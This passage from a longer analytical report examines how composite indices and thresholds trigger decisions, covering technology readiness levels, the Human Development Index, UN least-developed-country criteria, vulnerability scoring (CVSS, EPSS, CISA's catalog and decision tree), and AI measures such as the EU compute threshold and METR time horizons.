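Boeing's former head of program management said integration levels had helped the company find problems at key connections early. But many of the participants thought that requiring them would add cost and delay, and some estimated that introducing them could take five years or more. Richard Overstreet, who develops atomic clocks, saw some value in them for whoever funds a project, but said that for an engineer, "it is time spent not getting stuff done". NASA already checks connections through documents that specify them and through tests of the assembled system, so if those checks work, integration levels may add paperwork but no new information.

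One alternative is to add guidance to the existing scale. The workshop's chair, Paul Gaffney, noted that, according to the audit office's 2020 guide to readiness assessments, many experts believe the technology levels already cover integration. He was troubled that the guide included so little about integration levels. The guide's position is reasonable if assessors follow the strict definitions of the upper levels, but the NASA interviews suggest that they often don't.

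A scale also needs different definitions for different technologies. Scott Fisher, whose company led integration for the military AI program Project Maven, said the generic integration levels "do not help at all" with AI. Another panelist, Captain Xavier Lugo, said an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same as an 8 in AI. Both still saw some value in a shared vocabulary. Hirshorn wanted managers to use technology levels to describe risk rather than as a go/no-go test, and doubted that any equation combining the scales would be useful.

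*Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) revisited the team's earlier findings and noted that practitioners still ranked problems with complex systems highest, even though researchers had already addressed them. Integration levels were more than a decade old by then. Practitioners may not have known about them or may have found them too much trouble, but either way, publishing a supplementary indicator wasn't enough to solve the problem.

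### Whether the gate improved cost and schedule

The original scale has better evidence behind it than any of its additions. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 Defense Department programs. Programs whose technologies had reached at least level 7 by the start of full development finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by an average of 32 percent, the cost of each unit rose 30 percent, and the delay was 20 months. In a second study, of 37 weapon systems, guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns.

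These figures favor the level 7 gate that GAO recommended over the level 6 gate that the department adopted. A program at level 6 would pass the department's gate but belong to the group that ran late and over budget. The figures don't prove that a gate improves results. Programs with mature technology may be less ambitious or have better managers, in which case they would have done well without a gate.

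A third study found no significant correlation between carrying out a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or program performance. This doesn't contradict the other studies, since a program can assess its technology carefully, find that it isn't ready and go ahead anyway. To isolate the effect of the gate, researchers would need to compare programs that officials held back with similar programs that they allowed to proceed at the same readiness level.

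Even that comparison would miss one possible drawback of requiring a certain level by a certain review. Allen Farrington of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told the workshop that such requirements limit how much new technology gets into missions. If a requirement leads managers to choose older technology, their programs may finish on time and on budget, but the figures won't show the benefits they gave up.

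## The Human Development Index and what an average conceals

The Human Development Index (HDI) measures a country's condition, not a hazard, and no government evacuates a town or closes a school because of it. It combines health, education and income into one number between 0 and 1. It belongs with the other cases because it is a composite index with a published formula, so anyone can work out which trade-offs the formula hides. (Some of the numbers now used for AI are composite indices too.)

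The economist Mahbub ul Haq led the group that developed the index, which included Amartya Sen, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published it in its first Human Development Report in 1990. The group was unhappy that people judged a country's development by its income per person. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, quote Haq's complaint that such a measure values a gun several hundred times more than a bottle of milk.

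Sen cared about capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to live in ways they value, and at first doubted that such a crude number could capture them adequately. Sen recalled in the 1999 Human Development Report that Haq wanted a single number that was as crude as national income but reflected more of people's lives, because he thought nothing more complicated would compete with national income. Haq seems to have been right, since Klugman and Kovacevic, who both worked on the index at UNDP, name its simplicity as one of the main reasons for its success.

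### How the formula works

The index uses four figures for each country. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each.

| Figure | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 |
| Years of schooling a child starting now can expect | 0 | 18 |
| Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 |
| National income per person (2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices) | $100 | $75,000 |

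Each figure's score is the distance from the minimum to the country's value, divided by the distance from the minimum to the maximum. For income, UNDP first takes logarithms, because an extra dollar does less for people who are already rich. Income above $75,000 adds nothing. The two schooling scores are averaged to give one score for education, and the index is then the geometric mean of the three scores:

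HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023, which gives a health score of (60.8 − 20) ÷ 65 = 0.628. Its children could expect 10.4 years of schooling, but its adults averaged only 3.2, so its education score was 0.396. Its income of $3,806 per person gave a score of 0.550. The product of the three scores is 0.137, and the cube root of that is Benin's HDI, 0.515. UNDP classes anything below 0.550 as low human development, and 0.800 or more as very high.

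Countries in very different conditions can have almost the same HDI. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Kuwait scores 0.852 and Antigua and Barbuda scores 0.851. Kuwait's income per person is about twice as high ($56,612 against $27,387), but its adults average only 7.6 years of schooling, four fewer than adults in Antigua and Barbuda.

### From an arithmetic to a geometric mean

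Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. A country that scored 0.8 on all three would have had the same HDI, 0.80, as one that scored 1.0 on health, 0.9 on education and 0.5 on income. The second country's high scores in health and education would have fully made up for its low score in income.

The geometric mean instead multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The first country still gets 0.80, but the second gets the cube root of 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.77. The more uneven the scores are, the further the result falls below the ordinary average.

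Klugman and Kovacevic give two reasons for the change. First, people need at least a basic level of each of health, education and income to benefit from the other two. Access to education, for example, means little to someone who is starving. Second, with a geometric mean, multiplying every country's score on one dimension by the same amount does not change the ranking. The new HDI therefore avoids at least one version of the renumbering problem that affected the system readiness index.

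With the geometric mean, a high score in one dimension can still offset a low score in another, though by less than before, and the penalty for uneven scores is usually small. Kuwait scores about 0.93 for health, 0.70 for education and 0.96 for income. The arithmetic mean of these is 0.861, and the geometric mean is less than 0.01 lower. The two formulas rank most countries in much the same order.

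The penalty becomes severe only near the minimum. If any score is zero, the whole index is zero, however well the country does otherwise. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, doesn't find this absurd, since nothing else may matter much in a country where people die extremely young. But it means UNDP needs strong reasons for each minimum it sets, or has to check that other minimums would lead to similar conclusions.

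### The price of a year of life

Less visibly, the new formula valued a year of life far less in poor countries than in rich ones. Any index that combines income and life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would offset the effect of losing a year of life expectancy on each country's HDI in the 2010 rankings. In Zimbabwe, $0.51 per person per year was enough, compared with $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

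The amount follows from the formula. With a geometric mean, a year of life expectancy is worth

income × ln(income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In 2010 UNDP's minimum income was $163. Zimbabwe's income was about $176, and its life expectancy was 47, which was 27 years above the minimum. The logarithm of 176 ÷ 163 is only 0.077, so an extra year of life expectancy there was worth 176 × 0.077 ÷ 27, or about 50 cents. Under an arithmetic mean with the same limits, a year would have been worth about 10 percent of income in every country. In Zimbabwe that is $18, which is still very little but 35 times as much.

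Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the reports, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that the HDI is an index of capabilities and doesn't put a price on life. Income helps people who lack food and shelter a great deal but helps rich people very little, so it takes far more dollars to make up for a lost year in a rich country. The gap between 51 cents and $9,000 reflects this difference. Rodríguez also defended the new formula's principle that after a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic, a country should care more about improving health than before, which an arithmetic mean can't reflect.

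Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP could hardly call the trade-offs irrelevant when it had changed the formula to change them. Ravallion also argued that the declining value of a dollar was only part of the explanation, because the weight on life expectancy had fallen in poor countries. This seems right, since the old formula also used logarithms of income, so the logarithms can't account for the drop from $18 to 51 cents.

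A later defense is more convincing. Fleurbaey, responding to a similar criticism by the economist Sudhir Anand, separates how much a year of life benefits someone from how much priority others should give to providing it. Most people would rather live an extra year with Italy's income and schools than with Zimbabwe's, so it is reasonable for the year to add more to Italy's index. Saving lives in Italy would be more important only if the world's goal were to maximize the sum of all countries' scores, and hardly anyone wants that, since most people think the worst off should come first. But Fleurbaey concedes that UNDP publishes the scores without any such judgment about priority, which may confuse readers.

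Ravallion's preferred alternative to the HDI is an index designed by Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. A formula that ranks countries well may therefore be a bad guide to what a government should give up to raise its score.

The most extreme figure, Zimbabwe's 51 cents, also depended on where UNDP had set the minimum income, because Zimbabwe's income was just above the 2010 minimum. With today's minimum of $100, the formula above values a year of life at about $340 in Benin (9 percent of its income) and about $5,900 in Kuwait (10 percent). Few readers of the rankings would have looked up the minimum, let alone suspected that it affected the value of a year of life.

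### Inequality and gender

UNDP has kept the HDI and added other indices. The inequality-adjusted HDI lowers each of the three scores according to how unequal people are in that dimension. UNDP measures income inequality, for example, by how far the geometric mean of people's incomes falls below the arithmetic mean. If one person earns $1,000 and another $9,000, the arithmetic mean is $5,000 and the geometric mean is $3,000, which is 40 percent lower, so inequality is 0.4.

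For Nepal, inequality is 0.150 in life expectancy, 0.398 in schooling and 0.319 in income. Adjusting for these inequalities lowers its HDI from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 30 percent. *Measuring Human Development for the Anthropocene* (Chhibber, 2020) reports that the adjustment moved the United States from 13th to 25th and Brazil from 79th to 102nd, while Japan rose 15 places. But the adjusted index can't show whether the same people are poor, badly educated and likely to die young, because the three inequality figures come from different surveys.

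The Gender Development Index divides women's HDI by men's, so 1 means equality. Ecuador scores 0.998. Women's estimated income there is 21 percent lower than men's, but their slightly better results on health and education almost cancel the difference. UNDP added the index to reveal inequality between men and women, but like the HDI, it can hide inequality by letting better results in one area offset worse results in another.

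A second index, the Gender Inequality Index, covers things the HDI leaves out: deaths in childbirth, births to teenagers, women's share of seats in parliament, secondary education, and participation in the labor force. It runs from 0, for equality, to 1, and Germany scores 0.057.

### Counting what a household lacks

The Multidimensional Poverty Index starts with households instead of national averages. Surveyors check whether a household lacks each of ten things, and each one it lacks adds a fixed amount to its score.

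| Area | The household is deprived if | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | someone is undernourished; a child has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | nobody has completed six years of school; a school-age child isn't attending | 1/6 |
| Living standards | it lacks electricity, good sanitation, safe water, solid housing, clean cooking fuel or basic possessions | 1/18 |

A household counts as poor if its total is at least one third. Any two of the health and education deprivations are enough, as are all six living-standards deprivations together. In one of UNDP's invented examples, a household that has lost a child and cooks with wood scores 1/6 + 1/18, or 22 percent, which is below the cutoff. Another household, with an undernourished member and no electricity, good sanitation, safe water or clean fuel, scores 39 percent and counts as poor.

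A good result on one item can't cancel a bad one, since a household gets no credit for owning two cars or having a university graduate. Because all ten answers come from the same survey, the index also shows which deprivations fall on the same people, which the inequality-adjusted HDI can't do. But a single deprivation never makes a household poor, however serious. A family that has lost three children but lacks nothing else scores 1/6, below the poverty cutoff of one third. That cutoff is a judgment, and UNDP softens it by counting households between one fifth and one third as vulnerable and those at one half or more as severely poor.

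UNDP calculates the national figure by multiplying the share of people who are poor by their average score. If 80 percent of people are poor and their average score is 56.3 percent, the index is 0.45. The result is again a composite, but UNDP publishes both parts and how much each of the ten items contributes.

### Adjusting for pressure on the planet

In 2020 UNDP introduced an experimental adjustment to the HDI for environmental damage. UNDP scores each country on its carbon dioxide emissions per person and on the raw materials used to make what its people consume, averages the two scores, and multiplies the country's HDI by the result. The table shows five countries from UNDP's 2025 figures, which cover 2023.

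| Country | HDI | Adjusted HDI | Change in rank | Carbon dioxide (tonnes per person) | Materials (tonnes per person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.972 | 0.735 | −40 | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| Denmark | 0.962 | 0.792 | −6 | 4.6 | 26.4 |
| United Kingdom | 0.946 | 0.827 | +11 | 4.5 | 17.3 |
| Luxembourg | 0.922 | 0.479 | −122 | 10.7 | 74.2 |
| Costa Rica | 0.833 | 0.774 | +37 | 1.6 | 11.0 |

Iceland has the highest HDI, 0.010 above Denmark's, but in the adjusted ranking Iceland falls 40 places and Denmark falls 6. The drops in rank exaggerate the difference between them, because about 30 other countries have scores within the 0.057 gap between their adjusted scores.

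Luxembourg emits about as much carbon dioxide per person as Iceland, so its much larger fall comes from materials. The adjusted score alone doesn't show this. The ranking also depends on the maximum that UNDP chose for each measure, as its technical notes acknowledge. Both maximums are the highest on record, and both come from Qatar. Qatar emitted 76.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 1997, which makes even Iceland's 10 tonnes look modest.

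UNDP first tried a gentler adjustment. *Towards a new generation of human development metrics for the Anthropocene* (2020) subtracted the estimated cost of carbon emissions from each country's income, but even at $200 per tonne this hardly changed the HDI. Replacing life expectancy with years of healthy life also made almost no difference to the rankings, with a correlation of 0.997 between the old index and the new one. Both ideas concern real omissions, but people have little reason to look at a supplementary indicator that moves almost exactly with the headline scale.

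### Whether the additions have displaced the headline

The latest edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), came out on December 1 with two more indices. The pilot Planetary Hazards Index combines exposure to six dangers, including extreme heat, flooding and tropical cyclones. The Nature Relationship Index covers 152 countries and territories and measures whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded.

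UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) finds little statistical association between the new index and the HDI, so the new index does add information. But it is also an average, and the nearly equal scores for countries with low human development (0.62) and very high human development (0.61) hide different strengths. The poorer group does better on shared landscapes and a climate-friendly economy, while the richer group does better on urban open space and protected habitats.

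UNDP intends the new index to complement the HDI, not replace it, and nothing suggests that any of the additions has displaced the HDI in public use. UNDP's press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, opens with the slowdown in human development and when the world's HDI will reach the "very high" level. The HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, so UNDP now projects that the world will reach that level in about 2060 instead of 2030. Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) also leads with the HDI. It could easily have led with the rise in the number of people in multidimensional poverty, the first since measurement began in 2010, but it reports this further down.

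Coverage within countries also tends to focus on the headline score or rank. Shen (2026), in *China enters very high human development group*, reports for the Global Times that China's HDI has reached 0.813, which puts it in the top category and 74th in the world. A commentary in Bangladesh's Daily Star complains that people there mostly discuss whether the country has moved up or down the list. In 2025 Bangladesh slipped from 129th to 130th even though its HDI rose from 0.680 to 0.685.

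A few news stories can't establish how often officials use the other indices. The Multidimensional Poverty Index has its own annual publication, and an official deciding where to build schools would learn more from it than from the HDI. Still, outside attempts to replace the HDI have done no better than UNDP's additions. Chhibber reviews several and concludes that they haven't caught on. Some of them produce rankings close to the HDI's.

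### One index or a dashboard

The alternative to a better index is a dashboard, which displays several measures side by side without combining them. UNDP borrows an argument for dashboards from Sen, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. A driver needs to know both the car's speed and its fuel level, and one number could hardly warn of both speeding and an empty tank. A composite index also builds in judgments about how much each measure matters, which its designers rarely state. With a dashboard, people who disagree about those judgments can each apply their own.

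The case for an index is that people notice it. Chhibber considers the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals and their 169 targets too complicated to sum up briefly. A government that does badly on some of them can point to others, but it has to explain a fall in a single ranking. Haq favored a single number in 1990 for much the same reason. UNDP evidently accepts the arguments for both a dashboard and an index, since it proposed a new dashboard and the planetary pressures adjustment in the same chapter.

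Whether a single number or a set of separate measures is better depends on how people will use it. A single number usually attracts more attention, but a minister deciding what to fix needs the separate measures, and the HDI's three scores are easy to look up. If several measures are meant to trigger an action, someone has to specify in advance which combination of readings is enough.

### How a country stops being "least developed"

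The UN does this for its list of least developed countries, which receive benefits such as easier access to export markets and special help from donors. The Committee for Development Policy, a UN panel of independent experts, reviews the list every three years using three criteria. The thresholds below come from its 2024 review and apply until the next review in 2027.

| Criterion | To join the list | To leave it |
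|---|---|---|
| National income per person | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human Assets Index (health and education; higher is better) | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Economic and Environmental Vulnerability Index (higher is worse) | 36 or more | 32 or less |

A country must meet all three criteria to join. To qualify to leave, it must meet any two of them at two reviews in a row. It can also qualify on income alone if its income is at least three times the usual threshold, which currently means at least $3,918.

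The rule keeps small or temporary changes from altering a country's status. A human assets score of 63 is too high for a country to join the list and too low for it to leave, so an error of a point or two won't move it on and off. A country also can't leave after a single good review. Hurricane categories have neither protection, as Katrina's downgrade showed.

Requiring two of the three criteria prevents a moderately high income from making up for both poor health and high vulnerability, but it still lets a country leave the list with one serious weakness. Bhutan left in 2023 after meeting the income and human assets criteria, although it was still too vulnerable to meet the third. Under the income-only route, a high enough income can make up for failing both of the other criteria, as it did for Equatorial Guinea, an oil producer that left in 2017.

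Meeting the thresholds doesn't remove a country automatically. The Committee also considers the country's own views and the likely effects of losing the benefits before deciding whether to recommend removal. The UN's Economic and Social Council has to endorse the recommendation before the General Assembly takes it up, and the country normally gets at least three years to prepare. The Committee recommended removing Tuvalu in 2012, but the Council repeatedly put off a decision because of the low-lying islands' extreme vulnerability. That vulnerability hadn't affected Tuvalu's eligibility under the rule, because the country had met the other two criteria.

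The rule still uses averages. The Human Assets Index is an arithmetic mean of six measures, including child deaths, stunted growth and adult literacy, and the vulnerability index is an arithmetic mean of eight. High literacy can therefore offset a high rate of child deaths before anyone counts how many criteria the country has met.

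## Software vulnerability scores and the likelihood of attack

Researchers and software makers publish tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities a year, flaws that could let an attacker read, change or disable something. Many organizations choose which to fix first with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. They may have only days to act on a score.

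*Cyber Essentials* (2026), the British National Cyber Security Centre's requirements for a security certificate, requires organizations to install an update within 14 days of its release if it "addresses vulnerabilities with a CVSS v3 base score of 7 or above". The deadline also applies if the software's maker calls the flaws critical or high risk, or gives no details of how serious they are. When one update fixes several flaws, the most serious one determines whether the deadline applies. Since April 2026, missing the deadline has meant automatically failing the certification, according to TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under Cyber Essentials’ new rules*.

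The payment card industry uses a lower threshold. Businesses that handle card data need an outside scan every three months, and a passing scan generally finds no flaw that scores 4.0 or higher, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*.

Both rules use the score as a trigger, but a flaw does no harm until someone attacks it. Unlike hurricanes, attackers choose their targets. They look for easily exploited flaws in valuable systems, and they can switch targets when defenders fix a flaw.

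### Severity treated as risk

The rules use the base score, which depends only on fixed features of the flaw. Some features affect how easy an attack would be, such as whether it works over a network and whether the attacker needs an account or the victim's help. Others describe whether the attacker could read data, change it or shut the system down. For most flaws, version 3 of the formula turns each group into a subscore, adds the two and rounds up.

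Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet easily crash a program, but not read or change its data. It gets about 3.9 for ease of attack and 3.6 for damage, which add up to 7.5. Another flaw lets an attacker do all three, but only if conditions are right and the victim cooperates. It gets about 1.6 and 5.9, which also add up to 7.5. A high value on one part again compensates for a low value on the other, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of flaw it is.

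The base score also leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is reachable from the internet. CVSS has optional measures for both, but *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the US standards agency NIST distributes only base scores at scale. Most flaws seem never to be attacked. Of 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022, sensors had detected attempts to exploit 12,243, or 6.4 percent, since mid-2016.

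Some of the sharpest criticism of CVSS came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Art Manion, who worked there and had contributed to CVSS, wanted information for better decisions about risk, but in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) he described finding only a flaw's severity and immediate impact. A year later, the institute's *Towards Improving CVSS* argued that organizations were misusing severity as a risk score. According to a summary by IBM, this misuse can make the score unreliable for deciding what to fix first.

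The institute's researchers also objected that nobody had justified the formula. Its designers had experts sort real flaws into severity groups and then chose constants to match those groups, so the formula at best reproduces expert opinion. It also adds ease of attack to damage, although risk analysts normally multiply likelihood by harm. Kujawski made a similar complaint about the system readiness level. Both formulas do arithmetic on what are really ranks.

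People don't apply the ratings consistently, either. In a follow-up survey of 59 CVSS users, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) found that 68 percent gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated in the main study. Whether the British deadline applies to a flaw near 7 could therefore depend on who scores it, or when. Most participants knew about the system's problems but still found it useful.

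FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, accepts part of the criticism. Its *User Guide* for version 3.1 emphasizes that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

### What version 4 added

Version 4, from 2023, gives the scores different names to make this harder to ignore. CVSS-B is the base score alone, CVSS-BT adds information about threats, CVSS-BE adds information about the user's environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems.

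CVSS 4.0 also has six supplementary indicators. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists them as safety, whether attackers can automate the attack, recovery, value density, the effort of responding and the provider's own view of urgency. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that they don't change the score.

If a user supplies no information about threats or environment, the formula uses worst-case values. An organization that still relies on the base score will therefore treat a flaw that nobody is attacking as if attackers were using it. The 2026 edition of the British rule still refers to the version 3 base score, not the new version.

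### Estimating the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that anyone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, not how severe the flaw is. Volunteers at FIRST have published daily scores since January 2021.

For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on 6.4 million records of attempted attacks from companies and nonprofits that monitor networks. They also gathered nearly 1,500 facts about each flaw, including its age, who makes the software, whether anyone has published working attack code, and its CVSS ratings. The model is a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. If someone publishes attack code for an old flaw, the flaw's EPSS score can rise the same day, while its base score does not change.

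Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a team can combine them. If it has 20 flaws at 5 percent each, and they are independent, the chance that someone will try to exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The team's own chance of a break-in could be far lower, because EPSS counts attempts against anyone, including failed ones.

The sensors detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognize, and they mostly monitor internet-facing systems, so they are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. A low score for a flaw in a medical device is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score for a flaw in a web server. EPSS also needs updating. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which now maintains the model, reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years.

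### A list of flaws already under attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2021. CISA adds a flaw once there is evidence that attackers have used it, and civilian federal agencies then have to fix it by a set date. By early December 2026 the catalog had 1,814 flaws with due dates, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

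A listing is better evidence of danger than a high severity score, but CISA usually lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it. runZero's *KEVology* finds that widely available attack tools often appear days, weeks or years before CISA lists the flaw. It also finds that attackers can use only 32 percent of the listed flaws immediately to get into a system. CISA didn't penalize agencies that missed the deadlines in its original order, as SecurityWeek notes.

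### How many flaws each strategy catches

Jacobs and colleagues compared these methods using every flaw published as of December 1, 2022. They then checked which flaws were attacked over the next 30 days and found almost 8,000.

| Flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Share of attacked flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS 8.8% or higher | 7.3% | 82% |
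| EPSS 36% or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% |
| In the CISA catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% |

A team following EPSS could catch as many attacked flaws as one following the CVSS "7 or higher" rule, with an eighth of the repairs. This matters because the median company in an earlier study fixed only 15.5 percent of its open flaws in a month. CVSS carries some information, since the rule selects 58 percent of flaws and catches 82 percent of the attacked ones, while picking the same number at random would catch about 58 percent. But raising the cutoff to make the work manageable loses most of the benefit.

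Empirical Security repeated the comparison in early 2025 with about 239,000 flaws. The rule of repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher selected 50.7 percent of them, including 74.6 percent of those that attackers later exploited. EPSS version 4 selected only 6 percent of the flaws but included roughly as many of the exploited ones. About 47 percent of the flaws it selected were later exploited, compared with 6 percent under the CVSS rule.

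The advantage is too large to dismiss, but the test favors EPSS. The model's developers ran it, and the same kinds of sensors supplied both the training data and the list of attacked flaws, so an attack the sensors missed couldn't count against the model. The test also gives one failed attempt the same weight as many successful break-ins, so a catalog of the few flaws that did the most damage would score badly.

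Counting flaws can also exaggerate the work, because one update may fix dozens. The British scheme requires automatic updates where possible, so the "7 or higher" rule may add very little work for a small business whose laptops update automatically. Saving work matters more to an organization that has to test each update before installing it on thousands of machines.

### More flaws and less time

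Researchers and makers published 25,068 new flaws in 2022. Dynatrace's *How CISA BOD 26-04 is reshaping the vulnerability remediation approach* reports more than 48,000 in 2025. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Advocates EPSS Amid Rising Vulnerability Exploitation* reports that NIST has since limited updates to its vulnerability database because of the volume. This is a problem for any rule based on a score, because an unscored flaw can't meet a threshold such as 7. The British rule partly covers this gap by applying the deadline when the maker gives no severity.

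Attackers have also become faster. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a study by the security company Qualys of more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organizations, finds that exploitation now begins on average seven days before a fix exists. No repair deadline can prevent those attacks. The share of critical flaws still unfixed after a week or a month has also grown.

AI is probably part of the reason, but these figures don't show how large a part. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA links AI to the growing number of flaws found and the shrinking time for repairs. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is more tentative about the speed of attacks, warning only that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have. The Qualys records cover four years, and the number of new flaws had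 already risen 24 percent in 2022.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a security guide that advised teams to fix everything in CISA's catalog and then use EPSS for the rest, according to O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate*. Either a listing or a high EPSS score is then enough to prompt a repair, so a low score can't cancel a listing. A fifth version of EPSS came out in June. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 and the old version 0.514 on the same data, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1.

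### A table of deadlines instead of a score

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the part of the Software Engineering Institute where Manion worked, developed decision trees that it describes as an attempt to improve on CVSS. An organization answers a few questions about a flaw, and each set of answers leads to an action instead of a number.

On June 10, 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to use a tree of this kind. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the order replaced two earlier ones and that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. Agencies using the tree check whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use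 the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| System exposed | Attack automatable | Control gained | Not in catalog | In catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus check |
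| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus check |

The "check" is a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in. It addresses attacks that start before a fix exists, because repairing the flaw doesn't remove an intruder.

The same flaw can now have different deadlines on different systems. If attackers can automate the attack and take total control, but CISA hasn't listed the flaw, an agency has three days to fix it on a public website and 60 days on an internal system. Severity alone no longer sets the deadline, because an unlisted flaw that gives total control can wait for the next upgrade if the system isn't exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. Keeping a system off the internet offsets some of the danger, which is a form of compensation, but anyone can find that trade-off in the table and dispute it, whereas it would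 be hard to see in the constants of the CVSS formula.

The table still leaves out how important the system is, so an internal payroll server and an internal lunch menu would get the same deadline. Sunil Gottumukkala, who runs a software repair company, told Mascellino that knowing attackers use a flaw is half the job, and "the other half is whether it matters in your environment."

The answers also have to be right. CISA publishes three of them for every flaw, but each agency must work out which of its systems are exposed. To help keep those answers current, CISA (2026) requires agencies to label exposed systems and confirm their internet addresses every quarter. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for the US government, goes further on automation by requiring providers without evidence to the contrary to assume that attackers can automate an attack.

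CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the autumn. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday, October 27, that agencies had two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, although it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that anyone will make sure agencies assess their risks properly, given deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget. Agencies don't have to follow the new timelines in every case until December 7, 2026, so it is too early to know whether the table leads to fewer break-ins than the scores did.

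## The numbers now used for AI, and how uneven the abilities behind them are

The clearest numerical trigger in force for AI is the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act (2024). Officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this total in about 29 days. A developer whose model passes the threshold has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

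Because this is only a presumption, a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its abilities or impact are comparable. The Act lists criteria for this, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of business and individual users. It gives no formula for combining them, so the Commission must use judgment.

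Training compute doesn't measure the quality of the data and training methods, which can make one model more capable than another trained with the same number of operations. It also excludes the computation a model does after release, although models often give better answers when they can spend longer on a problem. And it doesn't show whether a model is strong in biology, programming or neither.

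### How long a task AI can complete

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known figures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared METR's chart of these figures, which makes the time horizon a headline scale for AI progress in general.

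METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do each task and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, but its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, describes new tasks that take people far longer and continued exponential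 progress in some abilities.

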